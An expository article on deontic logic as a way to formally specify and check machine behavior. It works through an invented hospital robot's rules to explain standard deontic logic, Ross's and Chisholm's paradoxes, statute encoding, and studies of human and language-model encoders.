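# Deontic logic and formalized norms as specifications for machine behavior

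## What a norm is and how logic writes it down

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from a Greek word for what is binding. It studies what follows from claims like "somebody ought to shut the door", while ordinary logic deals with claims like "the door is shut". Most of the field is based on a comparison between "obligatory" and "necessary", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces to Islamic thought of the tenth century at the latest, and to European authors before the fourteenth. The symbolic version became an established subject in the early 1950s, after an isolated attempt in 1926, and by the late 1980s computer scientists were using it to describe how programs ought to behave.

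An artificial agent, whether a robot or software, often works among people who already have rules of conduct, and somebody may want a program to check whether the agent follows them. The rules must first be written as a formal specification, a set of statements in a language with exact grammar and meaning, so that any two correct checkers give the same result for the same behavior. Engineers routinely write such specifications for brakes and network protocols. The usual methods suit rules of conduct less well, because a rule of conduct still applies when someone breaks it.

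### Norms and requirements

A norm is a rule that makes conduct obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and that still applies when an agent violates it. A speed limit, for example, still binds a driver while she is speeding, and further rules fix the penalty. Her violation doesn't mean the traffic code is faulty. An ordinary software requirement might state that a robot's motor must stop within half a second after someone presses the emergency button. If the motor takes two seconds, the robot is faulty and engineers repair it, but the requirement doesn't specify how the robot should behave until then.

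*Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's overview from the late 1990s of deontic logic and its uses in computing, gives the example of a library database. Borrowers ought to return books within three weeks, but some do not. A database rejects any entry that would break a "hard" constraint, such as the constraint that every loan has a borrower. If the three-week rule were a hard constraint, the database could not record that a book is overdue, and the library needs that record to send a reminder. The rule therefore has to be a "soft" constraint, one that the data ought to satisfy but can violate.

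The same overview reports a criterion from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, two researchers who worked on norms in computer systems. They hold that deontic logic is worth using wherever a system must represent and reason about the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. A specification that describes only correct behavior does not need a separate symbol for "ought". Designers need one when they also want to state what the system should do after something has gone wrong. In fault-tolerant systems, for example, they cannot rule out undesired behavior altogether, so they specify corrective action.

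Whether a sentence is a norm or a requirement is partly the designer's choice. McNamara and Prakken observe that physical enforcement is best for many access rules, while in other settings users resist rigid control and the aim becomes detecting breaches instead of preventing them. A hospital that wants to keep a robot out of a room could lock the door. It would then need no rule for what the robot should do once inside, but a doctor who needed the robot there would have to unlock the door first.

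### Five invented rules for a hospital robot

The example below uses an invented hospital, robot and set of rules. The robot carries medicine between rooms and can run a disinfection cycle on itself.

- **R1.** Do not enter the isolation room.
- **R2.** If you stay out of the isolation room, do not run the disinfection cycle.
- **R3.** If you enter the isolation room, run the disinfection cycle.
- **R4.** If a doctor orders you into the isolation room, you may enter it.
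- **R5.** Deliver requested medicine to the requesting room within 10 minutes.

Three of these rules cause problems when written in logic, though a nurse would understand them at once and would probably see nothing wrong with them. R3 raises the problem of violation because, without a doctor's order, it applies only to a robot that has already broken R1. Chisholm's paradox, the best-known puzzle in the field, has this pattern. R4 raises the problem of exceptions because it permits something that R1 forbids, and R1 contains no "unless". R5 raises the problem of conflict because the request for medicine may come from the isolation room.

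### Obligation, permission and prohibition in symbols

Ernst Mally, an Austrian philosopher, published the first symbolic system of deontic logic in 1926. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes its technical flaw as the collapse of what ought to be into what is the case. Nobody can violate a norm in such a system, so it cannot serve as a logic of norms.

The modern subject starts with *Deontic Logic*, a paper that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in the journal *Mind* in 1951 (reprinted as von Wright, 1956). Von Wright leaves permission undefined and uses it to define the other notions. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. If both the act and its omission are permitted, he calls the act indifferent. His example is smoking in a smoking compartment, where a passenger may smoke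 or refrain.

Most later authors start from obligation instead, which makes no difference to the result. With O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that", F for "it is forbidden that" and ¬ for "not", the definitions are

P A = ¬O¬A  (A is permitted if its negation is not obligatory)

F A = O¬A  (A is forbidden if its negation is obligatory).

Let *e* stand for "the robot is in the isolation room". R1 can then be written as O¬e, F e, or ¬P e. The three formulas are equivalent, so a specification needs only one of them.

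Von Wright applied O and P to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. In the version that became usual, they apply to propositions, which describe states of affairs. A checker can look up whether the robot is in the room more easily than it can decide what kind of act the robot is performing. But rewriting "the robot must stay out" as "it must be the case that the robot is not in the room" loses the information about who must act. A porter could satisfy or break the second sentence by carrying the robot out or in.

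P is also a thin notion of permission, since P A means by definition only that there is no obligation against A. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) write in *Deontic Logic* that logicians long took this, naively, to be all there is to permission, and that they now also work with explicit permissions and with permissions that make an exception to an existing obligation. R4 clearly makes such an exception. If a doctor gives the order and we write R4's permission as P e, it becomes ¬O¬e by definition, which contradicts R1.

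### Standard deontic logic

Saul Kripke's work around 1960 gave the notation a meaning. Kripke interpreted "necessary" as "true in every possible world", where a possible world is a complete way things might be. For obligation, logicians replaced "every possible world" with "every ideal world". The worlds that are ideal relative to a world *w* are those in which everything goes as the norms of *w* require. O A is true at *w* if A holds in all of these worlds, P A is true if A holds in at least one, and F A is true if A holds in none. Every world must also have at least one ideal alternative. The resulting system is standard deontic logic, or SDL.

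The model for the invented robot is small enough to write out in full. Let *c* stand for "the disinfection cycle is running", which gives four combinations of *e* and *c*. R1 rules out as ideal the two in which the robot is in the isolation room. R2, read as "it is obligatory that, if the robot is out, the cycle is off", rules out the combination of robot out and cycle on. The only ideal combination left is robot out and cycle off. Suppose the robot has gone in. The actual world is then not among its own ideal alternatives, which is how the model represents a violation. O¬e is still true there, because its truth depends on the ideal worlds and not on what the robot did.

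If something is necessarily true, it is true, but we cannot infer from O A whether A holds. Von Wright had pointed out in 1951 that we also cannot infer from someone's performing an act whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

Two principles do most of the work in SDL.

**K:** from O(A→B) and O A, infer O B.

**D:** never both O A and O¬A.

K holds because, if every ideal world satisfies both "if A then B" and A, every ideal world satisfies B. Applied to R1 and R2 as read above, K yields O¬c, the obligation to leave the cycle off. Von Wright thought K intuitively obvious. He stated it in terms of commitment (if doing what we ought to do commits us to something else, we ought to do that too) and verified it with an eight-row truth table. But K applies here because of how we chose to read R2, and that choice has consequences.

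D follows from the condition that there is always at least one ideal world. If O A and O¬A were both true, A would have to be both true and false in that world. Von Wright's own argument for D was more informal. If an act and its omission were both forbidden, the agent would be forbidden to act in any way. He asked whether such a prohibition is illogical and found that intuition gave no clear answer. He then restated it as the claim that the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, which he thought ordinary language rejects. This is fairly weak support for a law of logic. Real rule books have several authors, and one department can require what another prohibits. Because of D, SDL cannot consistently describe such a rule book as a set of obligations.

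SDL also contains a rule that every logical truth is obligatory. Von Wright had rejected this rule because he saw no logical ground for holding that people are obliged to do what they cannot fail to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later logicians kept it mostly for convenience, because it places SDL within a well-studied family of systems. Broersen and colleagues call the word "standard" a misnomer, since nobody in the field now treats SDL as the standard, but logicians still describe other systems by comparing them with it.

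Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found another way to write the same ideas, and it comes closer to how a checker works. Anderson's version takes the logic of necessity and adds a proposition *s*, read as "some norm has been violated". O A then means that, necessarily, if A is false, *s* is true. An additional axiom guarantees that *s* is avoidable. "The robot ought to stay out" becomes "if the robot is in, there is a violation", which contains no "ought". But *s* indicates only that some norm was broken, so a hospital that wanted to know which of the five invented rules the robot had broken would need a separate proposition for each.

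### Ross's paradox

In 1941, ten years before von Wright's paper, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described a problem that later arose in SDL. Let *m* stand for "the letter is mailed" and *b* for "the letter is burned".

1. O m. (It is obligatory that the letter is mailed.)
2. O(m → (m or b)). (If it is mailed, it is mailed or burned. This is a logical truth, and so obligatory.)
3. O(m or b). (From lines 1 and 2, by K.)

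Every step is correct, but line 3 looks like a duty that a person could fulfill by burning the letter. Von Wright's 1951 system produces the same result in a different way, because its laws include the step from "A is obligatory or B is obligatory" to "A or B is obligatory".

Logicians disagree about how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen blamed the paradox on an elementary confusion, and Hector-Neri Castañeda attributed the oddity to conversational habits, because nobody who knows that John ought to mail the letter would say merely that he ought to mail or burn it. Others, including Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Sven Ove Hansson, think the reasoning itself is wrong and have built systems in which the logical consequences of an obligation are not automatically obligatory.

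For a checker, the answer depends on what it counts. Under R5, the invented robot ought to deliver a packet of medicine, and by Ross's steps it ought to deliver the packet or drop it down the laundry chute. The derived duty causes no problem for a checker that looks only for violations, because the robot cannot break it without also breaking the original one. A checker that scores the share of duties fulfilled would give the robot credit for dropping the packet down the chute. A planning program that treats each derived duty as a separate goal would do worse still, because it could fulfill this one by choosing the chute, which may well be nearer than the patient.

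### Norms and statements about norms

An older doubt is whether a logic of norms can exist at all. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised it in 1937, and Ross named it after him in 1944 (Sievers, 2016). Karpov (2013), in *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma*, quotes Jørgensen's formulation: by the accepted definition of inference, only sentences that can be true or false may serve as premises and conclusions. Yet people evidently draw commands from other commands. "Deliver medicine to any room that requests it; room 12 has requested it; so deliver it to room 12" looks like a sound argument, although its first premise and its conclusion are commands, which are neither true nor false.

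The usual solution is to separate a norm from a statement that the norm is in force, which logicians call a normative proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the sentence "You may park here for one hour". An official with the power to do so can create a permission by saying this, while a passer-by who says it is reporting that a permission already exists, and may be wrong. Some philosophers doubt that the two uses exclude each other, since the official's words also make it true that the driver may park. The distinction still works well enough for most purposes, and Broersen and colleagues describe the logic of normative propositions as the mainstream approach, with a logic of imperatives as the alternative.

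If the truth of "the robot ought to stay out" depends on a set of norms, someone still has to explain how the set makes it true, and whether a set that requires A and requires B also requires both together. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, addresses this with a procedure that computes obligations from the norms and the facts. It represents each norm as a pair, a condition and what is required under that condition, and assigns the pair no truth value.

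A checker compares a record of what the robot did with normative propositions such as "under the hospital's rules, the robot was obliged at 10:42 to be outside the isolation room". Such a proposition is true or false, and someone can dispute it, for instance by showing that the ward withdrew R1 the day before. The command "stay out" is neither true nor false, so no one can dispute it in this way and the checker can't compare it with the record.

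This also affects whether axiom D should apply. Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine legal theorist whose position McNamara and Prakken summarize, held that two opposed obligations contradict each other in a logic of the norms themselves, but two reports that those obligations are in force do not, because one should be able to describe an inconsistent rule book without contradicting oneself. "The rules require the robot to enter" and "the rules require the robot to stay out" can both be true. A checker with D built into its reports could not tell the hospital about such a conflict, which is the defect the hospital most needs to know about.

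A similar problem arises when the rules don't cover a case. The invented rules, for example, don't cover whether the robot may play music in the corridor. In SDL everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so music that no rule forbids comes out as permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy, an extra operator meaning "according to the normative system", which can express that the system neither obliges, forbids nor permits something. With that operator, a checker can report "no rule covers this" separately from "this is allowed", and a ward sister would probably want to know which applies.

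## Turning a written rule into a norm statement

R5 of the invented rules reads "Deliver requested medicine to the requesting room within 10 minutes". Before a program can check the robot against this rule, somebody has to rewrite it as a norm statement with every element explicit. People who do this with statutes call both the work and its result encoding. In a 1986 paper, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues presented the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a list of if-then rules that a computer can query. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) treats that paper as the start of a long series of attempts at automated legal reasoning.

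### Seven questions about one rule

An encoder can take a rule such as R5 through the following questions.

1. *Whom does the rule bind?* R5 is a command without a subject. The rule book addresses the robot, so it binds the robot.
2. *Under what condition does it apply?* A room has requested medicine.
3. *What does it require?* That the robot deliver that medicine to that room.
4. *What kind of norm is it?* R5 is regulative, which means that it governs conduct. A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y" and defines something.
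5. *How long does the duty last, and must the content hold once or throughout?* Once, within ten minutes.
6. *What are the exceptions?* R5 states none.
7. *Which other rules or definitions does it rely on?* R5 cites no other rule, but it uses "requested" and "deliver", which the rule book never defines.

A rule's wording is a poor guide to the kind of norm it states. Section 12 of the Australian Copyright Act provides that a reference to "a Parliament" *shall* be read as covering the federal, state and territory legislatures, which is a definition. Section 40(2) lists matters to which a decision-maker *shall* have regard when deciding whether copying for research is fair. As Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Encoding legislation*, the word does impose a duty there. R5 is clearly a duty, but it depends on at least two constitutive norms. One must define what counts as a request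 (only an entry on the ward terminal, or also a nurse calling down the corridor?), and the other must define what counts as delivery.

The condition can be a fact or somebody's belief about a fact. *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (Lawniczak, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, analyzes the 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act and encodes parts of it. Article 21 of the proposal requires corrective action from providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules, so the duty can apply even when the system complies. R5 contains no such phrase, so if the network loses a nurse's request, R5 as encoded above still binds the robot, even though the robot cannot know about the request.

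Coders can also write an exception in two ways. The Copyright Act gives the owners of certain works a rental right that doesn't extend to computer programs. In a study by Witt and colleagues, one coder added "and is not a computer program" to the rule's condition. Another wrote a general rule, a contrary rule for computer programs and a statement that the contrary rule prevails. Both versions are technically sound.

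### Once before a deadline, or throughout

An achievement obligation requires its content to be true at least once between the start of the duty and the deadline, while a maintenance obligation requires it to be true throughout that period. R5 is an achievement obligation, and R1, "Do not enter the isolation room", is a maintenance obligation. If R1 were instead an achievement obligation, a robot could satisfy it by spending one second outside the room. If R5 were a maintenance obligation, the robot would violate it as soon as a request came in, because the medicine would not be there yet.

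The distinction also determines when a checker can report a breach or fulfillment. It can report a breach of R1 as soon as the robot is inside the isolation room, but it can report a breach of R5 only after the ten minutes are over. It can report that R5 is fulfilled as soon as the packet arrives, but it can't report that R1 is fulfilled while the robot could still enter the room, even if the robot has stayed out all day.

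Statutes often don't specify whether a requirement must be met once or continuously. Under the proposed AI Act, a national authority may approve only those assessment bodies that have satisfied the requirements of Article 33, and it must investigate if it suspects that an approved body no longer meets them. Lawniczak describes two readings. On the first, the body had to meet the requirements only once, before approval. If it stops meeting them a year later, it has violated nothing, and the duty to investigate is an ordinary duty with its own condition. On the second, the body must keep meeting the requirements, so the later failure is a violation and the investigation is a response to it. Given the same facts, a checker would report a violation only on the second reading.

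R5 also leaves open whether the robot must still deliver after the tenth minute. Any nurse would assume that it must, but the encoder has to state this explicitly, because if the duty lapses at the deadline, a robot that is one minute late has no duty to finish the trip.

### Two encodings of R5 that disagree

Suppose a nurse in room 12 requests medicine at 10:00. The robot arrives at 10:08 and puts the medicine in a tray by the door. The nurse is busy with the patient and doesn't pick it up until 10:13.

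| Element | Tray encoding | Hand encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the robot | the robot |
| Condition | a room has requested medicine | a room has requested medicine |
| Meaning of "deliver" | the robot has put the packet in the room | a member of staff in the room has taken the packet from the robot or its tray |
| Duration | once, within 10 minutes of the request | once, within 10 minutes of the request |
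| Verdict | fulfilled at 10:08 | violated at 10:10 |

Both encodings are defensible. Under the tray encoding, the robot is responsible only for what it controls, and it can't control when the nurse has a free hand. The hand encoding suits a ward where staff handle strong painkillers and don't want them left by a door. Neither encoding contains a logical error, and checking them against the text of R5 won't settle which is right.

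The rule also doesn't specify whether the ten minutes start at the nurse's request or when the pharmacy loads the robot. Two choices with two options each give four encodings, and *k* such choices give up to 2^k. Most of these encodings will give the same result in most cases. The hospital needs to find the cases where they differ and decide which result it wants.

Such choices are easy to miss. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, describes how French administrative agencies build their legal software. Lawyers write a detailed specification that is supposed to make the interpretation explicit, and programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute. A programmer who receives the instruction "packet in tray by minute ten" cannot tell that "in tray" was somebody's choice. The paper proposes that lawyers and programmers work together from the start,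 with the lawyers reviewing the code.

### What ought to be the case and what an agent ought to do

The first section noted that "it must be the case that the robot is not in the room" loses the information about who must act. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, argue that this difference is large enough to require two different logics. An ought-to-be norm describes the ideal states of a system, and an ought-to-do norm describes ideal behavior. They write the three-week library rule as

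[borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b)) ≤ 3 weeks

where *p* is the borrower, *b* is the book and the square brackets mean "after". The formula contains an action and the person who must perform it. The corresponding ought-to-be norm, that the book ought to be back in the library after three weeks, contains neither. Meyer and colleagues think that practical specifications need both kinds, and they propose a way of drawing conclusions about what to do from norms about what ought to be.

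The choice changes a checker's result whenever something other than the agent can bring about or prevent the required state. Suppose the robot's wheel jams at 10:04 and a passing nurse carries the packet to room 12 by 10:07. R5 has been fulfilled if it means that the medicine ought to be in the room by 10:10, but violated if it means that the robot ought to bring the medicine. The patient is equally well off either way, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the robot should use the second version, because under the first the robot gets credit for the nurse's work. The two versions would give the same result in every case if only the robot could move medicine.

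Lawniczak found that many duties in the proposed AI Act belong to particular parties, such as providers or importers. To express them, she turns to a family of logics with an operator for "agent *a* sees to it that *F*", which goes back to the philosopher Nuel Belnap. Her first experiment instead encodes part of Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, in standard deontic logic. She embeds this logic in higher-order logic to use a proof assistant, a program that checks and searches for formal proofs. One rule states that if a system uses subliminal techniques, causes harm and has the purpose of distorting behavior, then it ought to be the case that the system is prohibited. When she described a system with all three features, the software proved the conclusion. When she left out the purpose, it correctly produced a counterexample.

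The inference works, but the encoding is of limited use to a checker. "This system ought to be prohibited" assigns a status to the system but does not require anyone to refrain from anything. If a company sold the system anyway, "the system is prohibited" would not become false, so a checker looking for violations of that formula would miss the sale. An ought-to-do version would have to state that no provider may put the system on the market. Lawniczak extends her logics with agents later in the thesis.

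### How far human coders agree

The choices above would matter little if competent people regularly produced the same encoding. Witt and colleagues tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants, who encoded sections of the Copyright Act in a rule language based on defeasible deontic logic, which can express obligations, permissions and exceptions. Each assistant had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks. In the first week they worked on four exceptions to copyright infringement without any contact with one another. In the second week they agreed on a list of basic terms in a two-hour meeting, then encoded three other sections independently.

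The researchers compared each pair of coders by dividing the number of terms or rules they shared by the average number in their two files. They then cleaned the files by hand, which included standardizing the tense and spelling of terms. After that, they repeated the calculation.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
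| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on vocabulary apparently helps a lot with terms but much less with rules. Even with a shared list and tidied files, the coders had fewer than two in five rules in common. The study is small, and because the sections differed between the weeks, the meeting may not explain the whole increase.

The percentages also mix harmless differences with serious ones. Coders can write "If A or B, then C" as one rule or two without changing the outcome of any case. Other differences came from how finely the coders divided the text. One used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones. Since an Australian court has considered research and study separately, the single term may depart from the law. In the most consequential difference, one of the three coders wrote the matters to be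 considered under section 40(2) as plain statements, without an obligation operator, so a checker could not register a decision-maker's failure to consider them as a violation.

Such mistakes can be expensive. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to identify supposed welfare overpayments. Legal errors in the program led the government to wrongly raise hundreds of thousands of debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

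Their remedy follows the way Australian courts read statutes. The coder reads the provision, then the Act around it, then considers its purpose and, if doubt remains, the courts' general presumptions about statutory language. The coder then returns to the text, writes the rule and tests it on cases. Even then, the coder cannot certify the encoding as correct, because in Australia only the courts can conclusively interpret a statute, and they do so only in actual disputes. A hospital can settle doubts about R5 more easily, because whoever wrote it probably works in the same building and can explain what "deliver" was supposed to mean.

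### Encoding by language models

Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, so language models are an obvious thing to try. They tested eight, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 22 passages about complaint handling from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The models wrote rules in defeasible deontic logic, and the researchers compared these rules with an encoding by experts.

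In this comparison, the models never confused an obligation with a permission or prohibition, but they did not always get the whole rule right. When GPT-4o received one passage at a time, 68% of its rules matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion, and it found 32 of the 52 expert rules. When it received all the passages at once, 81% of its rules matched, but it found only 29 of the expert rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages from the code had the best balance, finding 36 of the 52 expert rules, with 80% of its own rules matching.

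These scores depend on the expert encoding, and studies disagree on how many rules it contains. An earlier study of the same passages, by Mauro Dragoni and colleagues, counted 36, while Horner and colleagues count 52. A model also scores lower if it splits one expert rule into several correct ones or encodes something in the text that the experts left out.

Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. Horner and colleagues show an encoding that contains four permissions to close a complaint but omits the prohibition to which they are exceptions, so a supplier who closes complaints at will violates nothing. The models also mishandled cross-references. They created a suitable term for "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but did not use it when they encoded that clause, so nothing could make the term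 true and the permission could never apply. They also named the same idea differently in different passages, such as "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days", which a reasoning program treats as unrelated.

Those models date from 2025 or before. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine newer models each encode ten provisions of EU law. They compare two encodings by their verdicts, without using an expert answer. A language model first identifies which parts of the encodings express the same legal concept. A solver then lists the combinations of facts on which one encoding gives "yes" and the other "no", and a language model turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge. Applied to the two encodings of R5, the method should produce a case close to that of the packet waiting in the tray.

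Encodings with mostly the same structure still disagreed about many cases. On Article 5 of the AI Act, the models split evenly over whether the ban covers a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided on this question. This is stronger evidence than the copyright experiment that competent encoders can reach opposite verdicts, because differences in naming and layout no longer count as disagreement. However, Vernie and Grabmair acknowledge that nobody can measure how accurately the language model matches concepts. Nine models that agree may also all have made the same mistake. Vernie and Grabmair also report that Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who had models encode the EU's data protection regulation, traced most failures to choices about abstraction and few to faulty logic. If that holds generally, better reasoning alone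 will not remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose what words like "deliver" mean.

### Words and judgments that resist encoding

Some rules leave such choices open on purpose. The Copyright Act uses the phrases "sufficient acknowledgment" and "the ordinary course of a business". Lawyers call such terms open-textured because nobody has settled in advance exactly what they cover. Witt and colleagues note that legislators may want this, since it keeps a statute usable when technology changes and lets courts apply it to unforeseen situations. An encoder who replaces "reasonable time" with "ten minutes" has changed the rule, possibly for the worse.

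Moral particularists, most famously the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, raise a more radical objection. They hold that no finite set of principles captures good moral judgment, because a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case may count against it in another. A patient's request for medicine is normally a reason to bring it, but if the patient is confused and has already had the dose, the request may be a reason to call a doctor instead. A rule could include an exception for confused patients, but particularists expect that it would always need more exceptions.

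Encoders can answer the objection about vague words by leaving the words vague and marking them. The coders in the copyright study put an asterisk in the description of any term that needed human interpretation and noted what to consult. Suppose the hospital changed R5 to "within a reasonable time" and the medicine took 25 minutes. A checker could still confirm that there was a request and that the right packet reached the right room. A person would then decide whether 25 minutes was reasonable. The checker could also work out the verdict for both possible answers and refer the question to a person only if the verdicts differ, which they presumably would not for a packet that never left the pharmacy.

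The Copyright Act's list of factors for deciding whether someone authorized an infringement is expressly incomplete, so a faithful encoding needs an extra marked term for anything else that may be relevant. Lawniczak mentions fuzzy logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, as a way to handle vague wording, but leaves it for later work. Someone would still have to use judgment to assign a degree, such as 0.7, to "reasonable".

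Marking is less effective against particularism. A marked term has a fixed place in its rule, so a "yes" always has the same consequence when the other facts are the same, and particularists doubt that moral reasons work this way. The hospital can reply that R5 is a rule it has issued, whatever the nature of morality, and that a checker can test whether the robot followed it. That seems right, but the checker then tests only compliance with R5, and the robot may have followed R5 on a night when it should have called a doctor. Marking also becomes less useful as the share of marked terms grows. A rule such as "treat patients with due consideration" is little more than one marked term, so the ward would have to decide almost the whole question itself.

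## Rules for what to do after a violation

R3 of the invented rules, "If you enter the isolation room, run the disinfection cycle", applies to a robot that has entered the room in violation of R1. It is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect once somebody has violated another obligation. Such obligations are common in everyday life. People who break a promise ought to apologize, and borrowers who return a book late must pay a fine.

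R3 contains no difficult words like "deliver", but it causes trouble when combined with R1 and R2 in one formal specification. The discussion below assumes that no doctor has ordered the robot into the room, so R4 does not apply.

### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963 with a story about Jones, a man whose neighbors need help. Jones ought to go and help them. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he doesn't go.

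The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A formal version should have both properties, but McNamara and Prakken report that every plausible version in SDL lacks one of them. R1, R2, R3 and the fact that the robot has gone in follow the same pattern. As before, *e* stands for "the robot is in the isolation room" and *c* for "the disinfection cycle is running".

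1. O¬e. (R1)
2. O(¬e → ¬c). (R2)
3. e → O c. (R3)
4. e. (The robot is in the isolation room.)
5. O¬c. (From lines 1 and 2, by K.)
6. O c. (From lines 3 and 4.)
7. Contradiction. (From lines 5 and 6, by D.)

Line 5 comes from deontic detachment, which infers "B is obligatory" from "given A, B is obligatory" and "A is obligatory". Line 6 comes from factual detachment, which starts from the fact A instead of the duty to bring A about. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and SDL allows both. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a checker that reasons in SDL could prove that the robot broke R5 on a day when it delivered every packet on time.

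Dropping D would block line 7, and some philosophers want to drop it anyway because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why this is a poor solution. Lines 5 and 6 would remain, so the robot would face a dilemma that the English rules do not contain. The cycle would also have to be both on and off in any ideal world, so there would be no ideal worlds. Every proposition would then be trivially true in all ideal worlds, which would make everything obligatory, including both playing music in the corridor and not playing it.

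### Moving the "ought"

In line 2 the O stands in front of the whole if-then sentence, while in line 3 it stands inside. An encoder can try the other positions. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won 2021) sets out all four combinations for Jones, and the results are the same for the robot.

| R2 written as | R3 written as | Result once the robot is in |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬e → ¬c) | e → O c | contradiction |
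| ¬e → O¬c | e → O c | consistent, but R2 follows from the fact *e* |
| O(¬e → ¬c) | O(e → c) | consistent, but R3 follows from R1 |
| ¬e → O¬c | O(e → c) | consistent, but R2 follows from *e* and R3 from R1 |

R3 is redundant because, in SDL, "A → B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. The robot is out of the isolation room in every ideal world, so every ideal world satisfies "if the robot is in, the cycle is on", as well as "if the robot is in, the cycle is off" and "if the robot is in, it plays music". R1 already implies R3 and countless sentences like it, so a hospital could delete R3 without changing any result. If R2 kept its original form, the checker would also still derive O¬c, a duty to leave the cycle off, while the robot was in the isolation room.

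The encoding in the table's second row is more defensible, and many programmers would probably write it without hesitation. It yields a duty to leave the cycle off while the robot is out and to run it while the robot is in. But while the robot is in, "if the robot is out, the cycle ought to be on" is just as true as R2. The checker therefore can't determine what the robot's duty would have been if it had stayed outside, which someone investigating the incident may well ask.

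### The pragmatic oddity

The same encoding gives O¬e and O c. In SDL two duties always combine into one, because all ideal worlds satisfy both, so the robot has the duty O(¬e and c), to be outside the isolation room with the cycle running. R2 forbids this combination. The corresponding duty for a promise is to keep it and apologize for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, called this result the pragmatic oddity. It isn't a contradiction, so a search for contradictions won't find it.

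A checker that looks at each duty separately may never encounter the combined one. A planning program that looks for a single state in which the robot fulfills all its duties would encounter it immediately. Governatori and Rotolo's *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity* allows two duties to combine only if neither depends on the violation of the other. The duty to run the cycle exists only because the robot has violated the duty to stay out, so the two stay separate. To apply this test, the program must record how it derived each duty.

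### The gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester published a puzzle that needs fewer premises. Smith ought not to kill his mother. If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, and in SDL the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory, so Smith ought to kill his mother.

A hospital could produce this puzzle by adding the harmless rule "If you enter the isolation room, enter slowly". Entering slowly is a way of entering, so once the robot goes in, SDL yields a duty to enter, which contradicts R1. The derivation uses no counterpart of R2, so an encoder can't avoid the contradiction by rewriting R2.

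Castañeda's work suggests that only the gentleness belongs inside the "ought". The rule then assumes the killing and governs only how it is done, so it implies no duty to kill. Other logicians reject the principle that the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory, as some do in response to Ross's letter paradox. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, object that someone told not to kill must surely be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling. A checker needs the same principle to infer "do not enter by the side door" from "do not enter".

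### Ranking worlds from better to worse

SDL makes no distinctions among non-ideal worlds. Prakken and Sergot see this as the source of the problem, because "if you kill, kill gently" requires comparing non-ideal worlds. In 1969 Bengt Hansson published a semantics that allows such comparisons, and David Lewis and Lennart Åqvist developed similar systems. These systems rank worlds by how good they are. They write a conditional obligation with a single two-place operator, O(B|A), read "given A, B is obligatory", which is true if B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. B is unconditionally obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds overall.

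One way to rank the robot's four combinations is to count broken rules.

| Rank | Robot | Cycle | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | out | off | none |
| 2 | in | on | R1 |
| 2 | out | on | R2 |
| 3 | in | off | R1 and R3 |

The rules become O¬e, O(¬c|¬e) and O(c|e). All three are true under this ranking because the best combination has the robot out, the better "out" combination has the cycle off, and the better "in" combination has it on. No rule follows from the other two. For example, swapping "in, on" with "in, off" in the ranking would reverse R3 but leave R1 and R2 true. The gentle murder case causes no contradiction, because "do not kill" concerns the best worlds of all and "kill gently" concerns the best worlds in which Smith kills.

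This works because a duty no longer carries over automatically to more specific circumstances. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but it doesn't follow that I should if you ask and I know it contains poison. Similarly, the cycle ought to be off, but it doesn't follow that it ought to be off given that the robot is in the isolation room.

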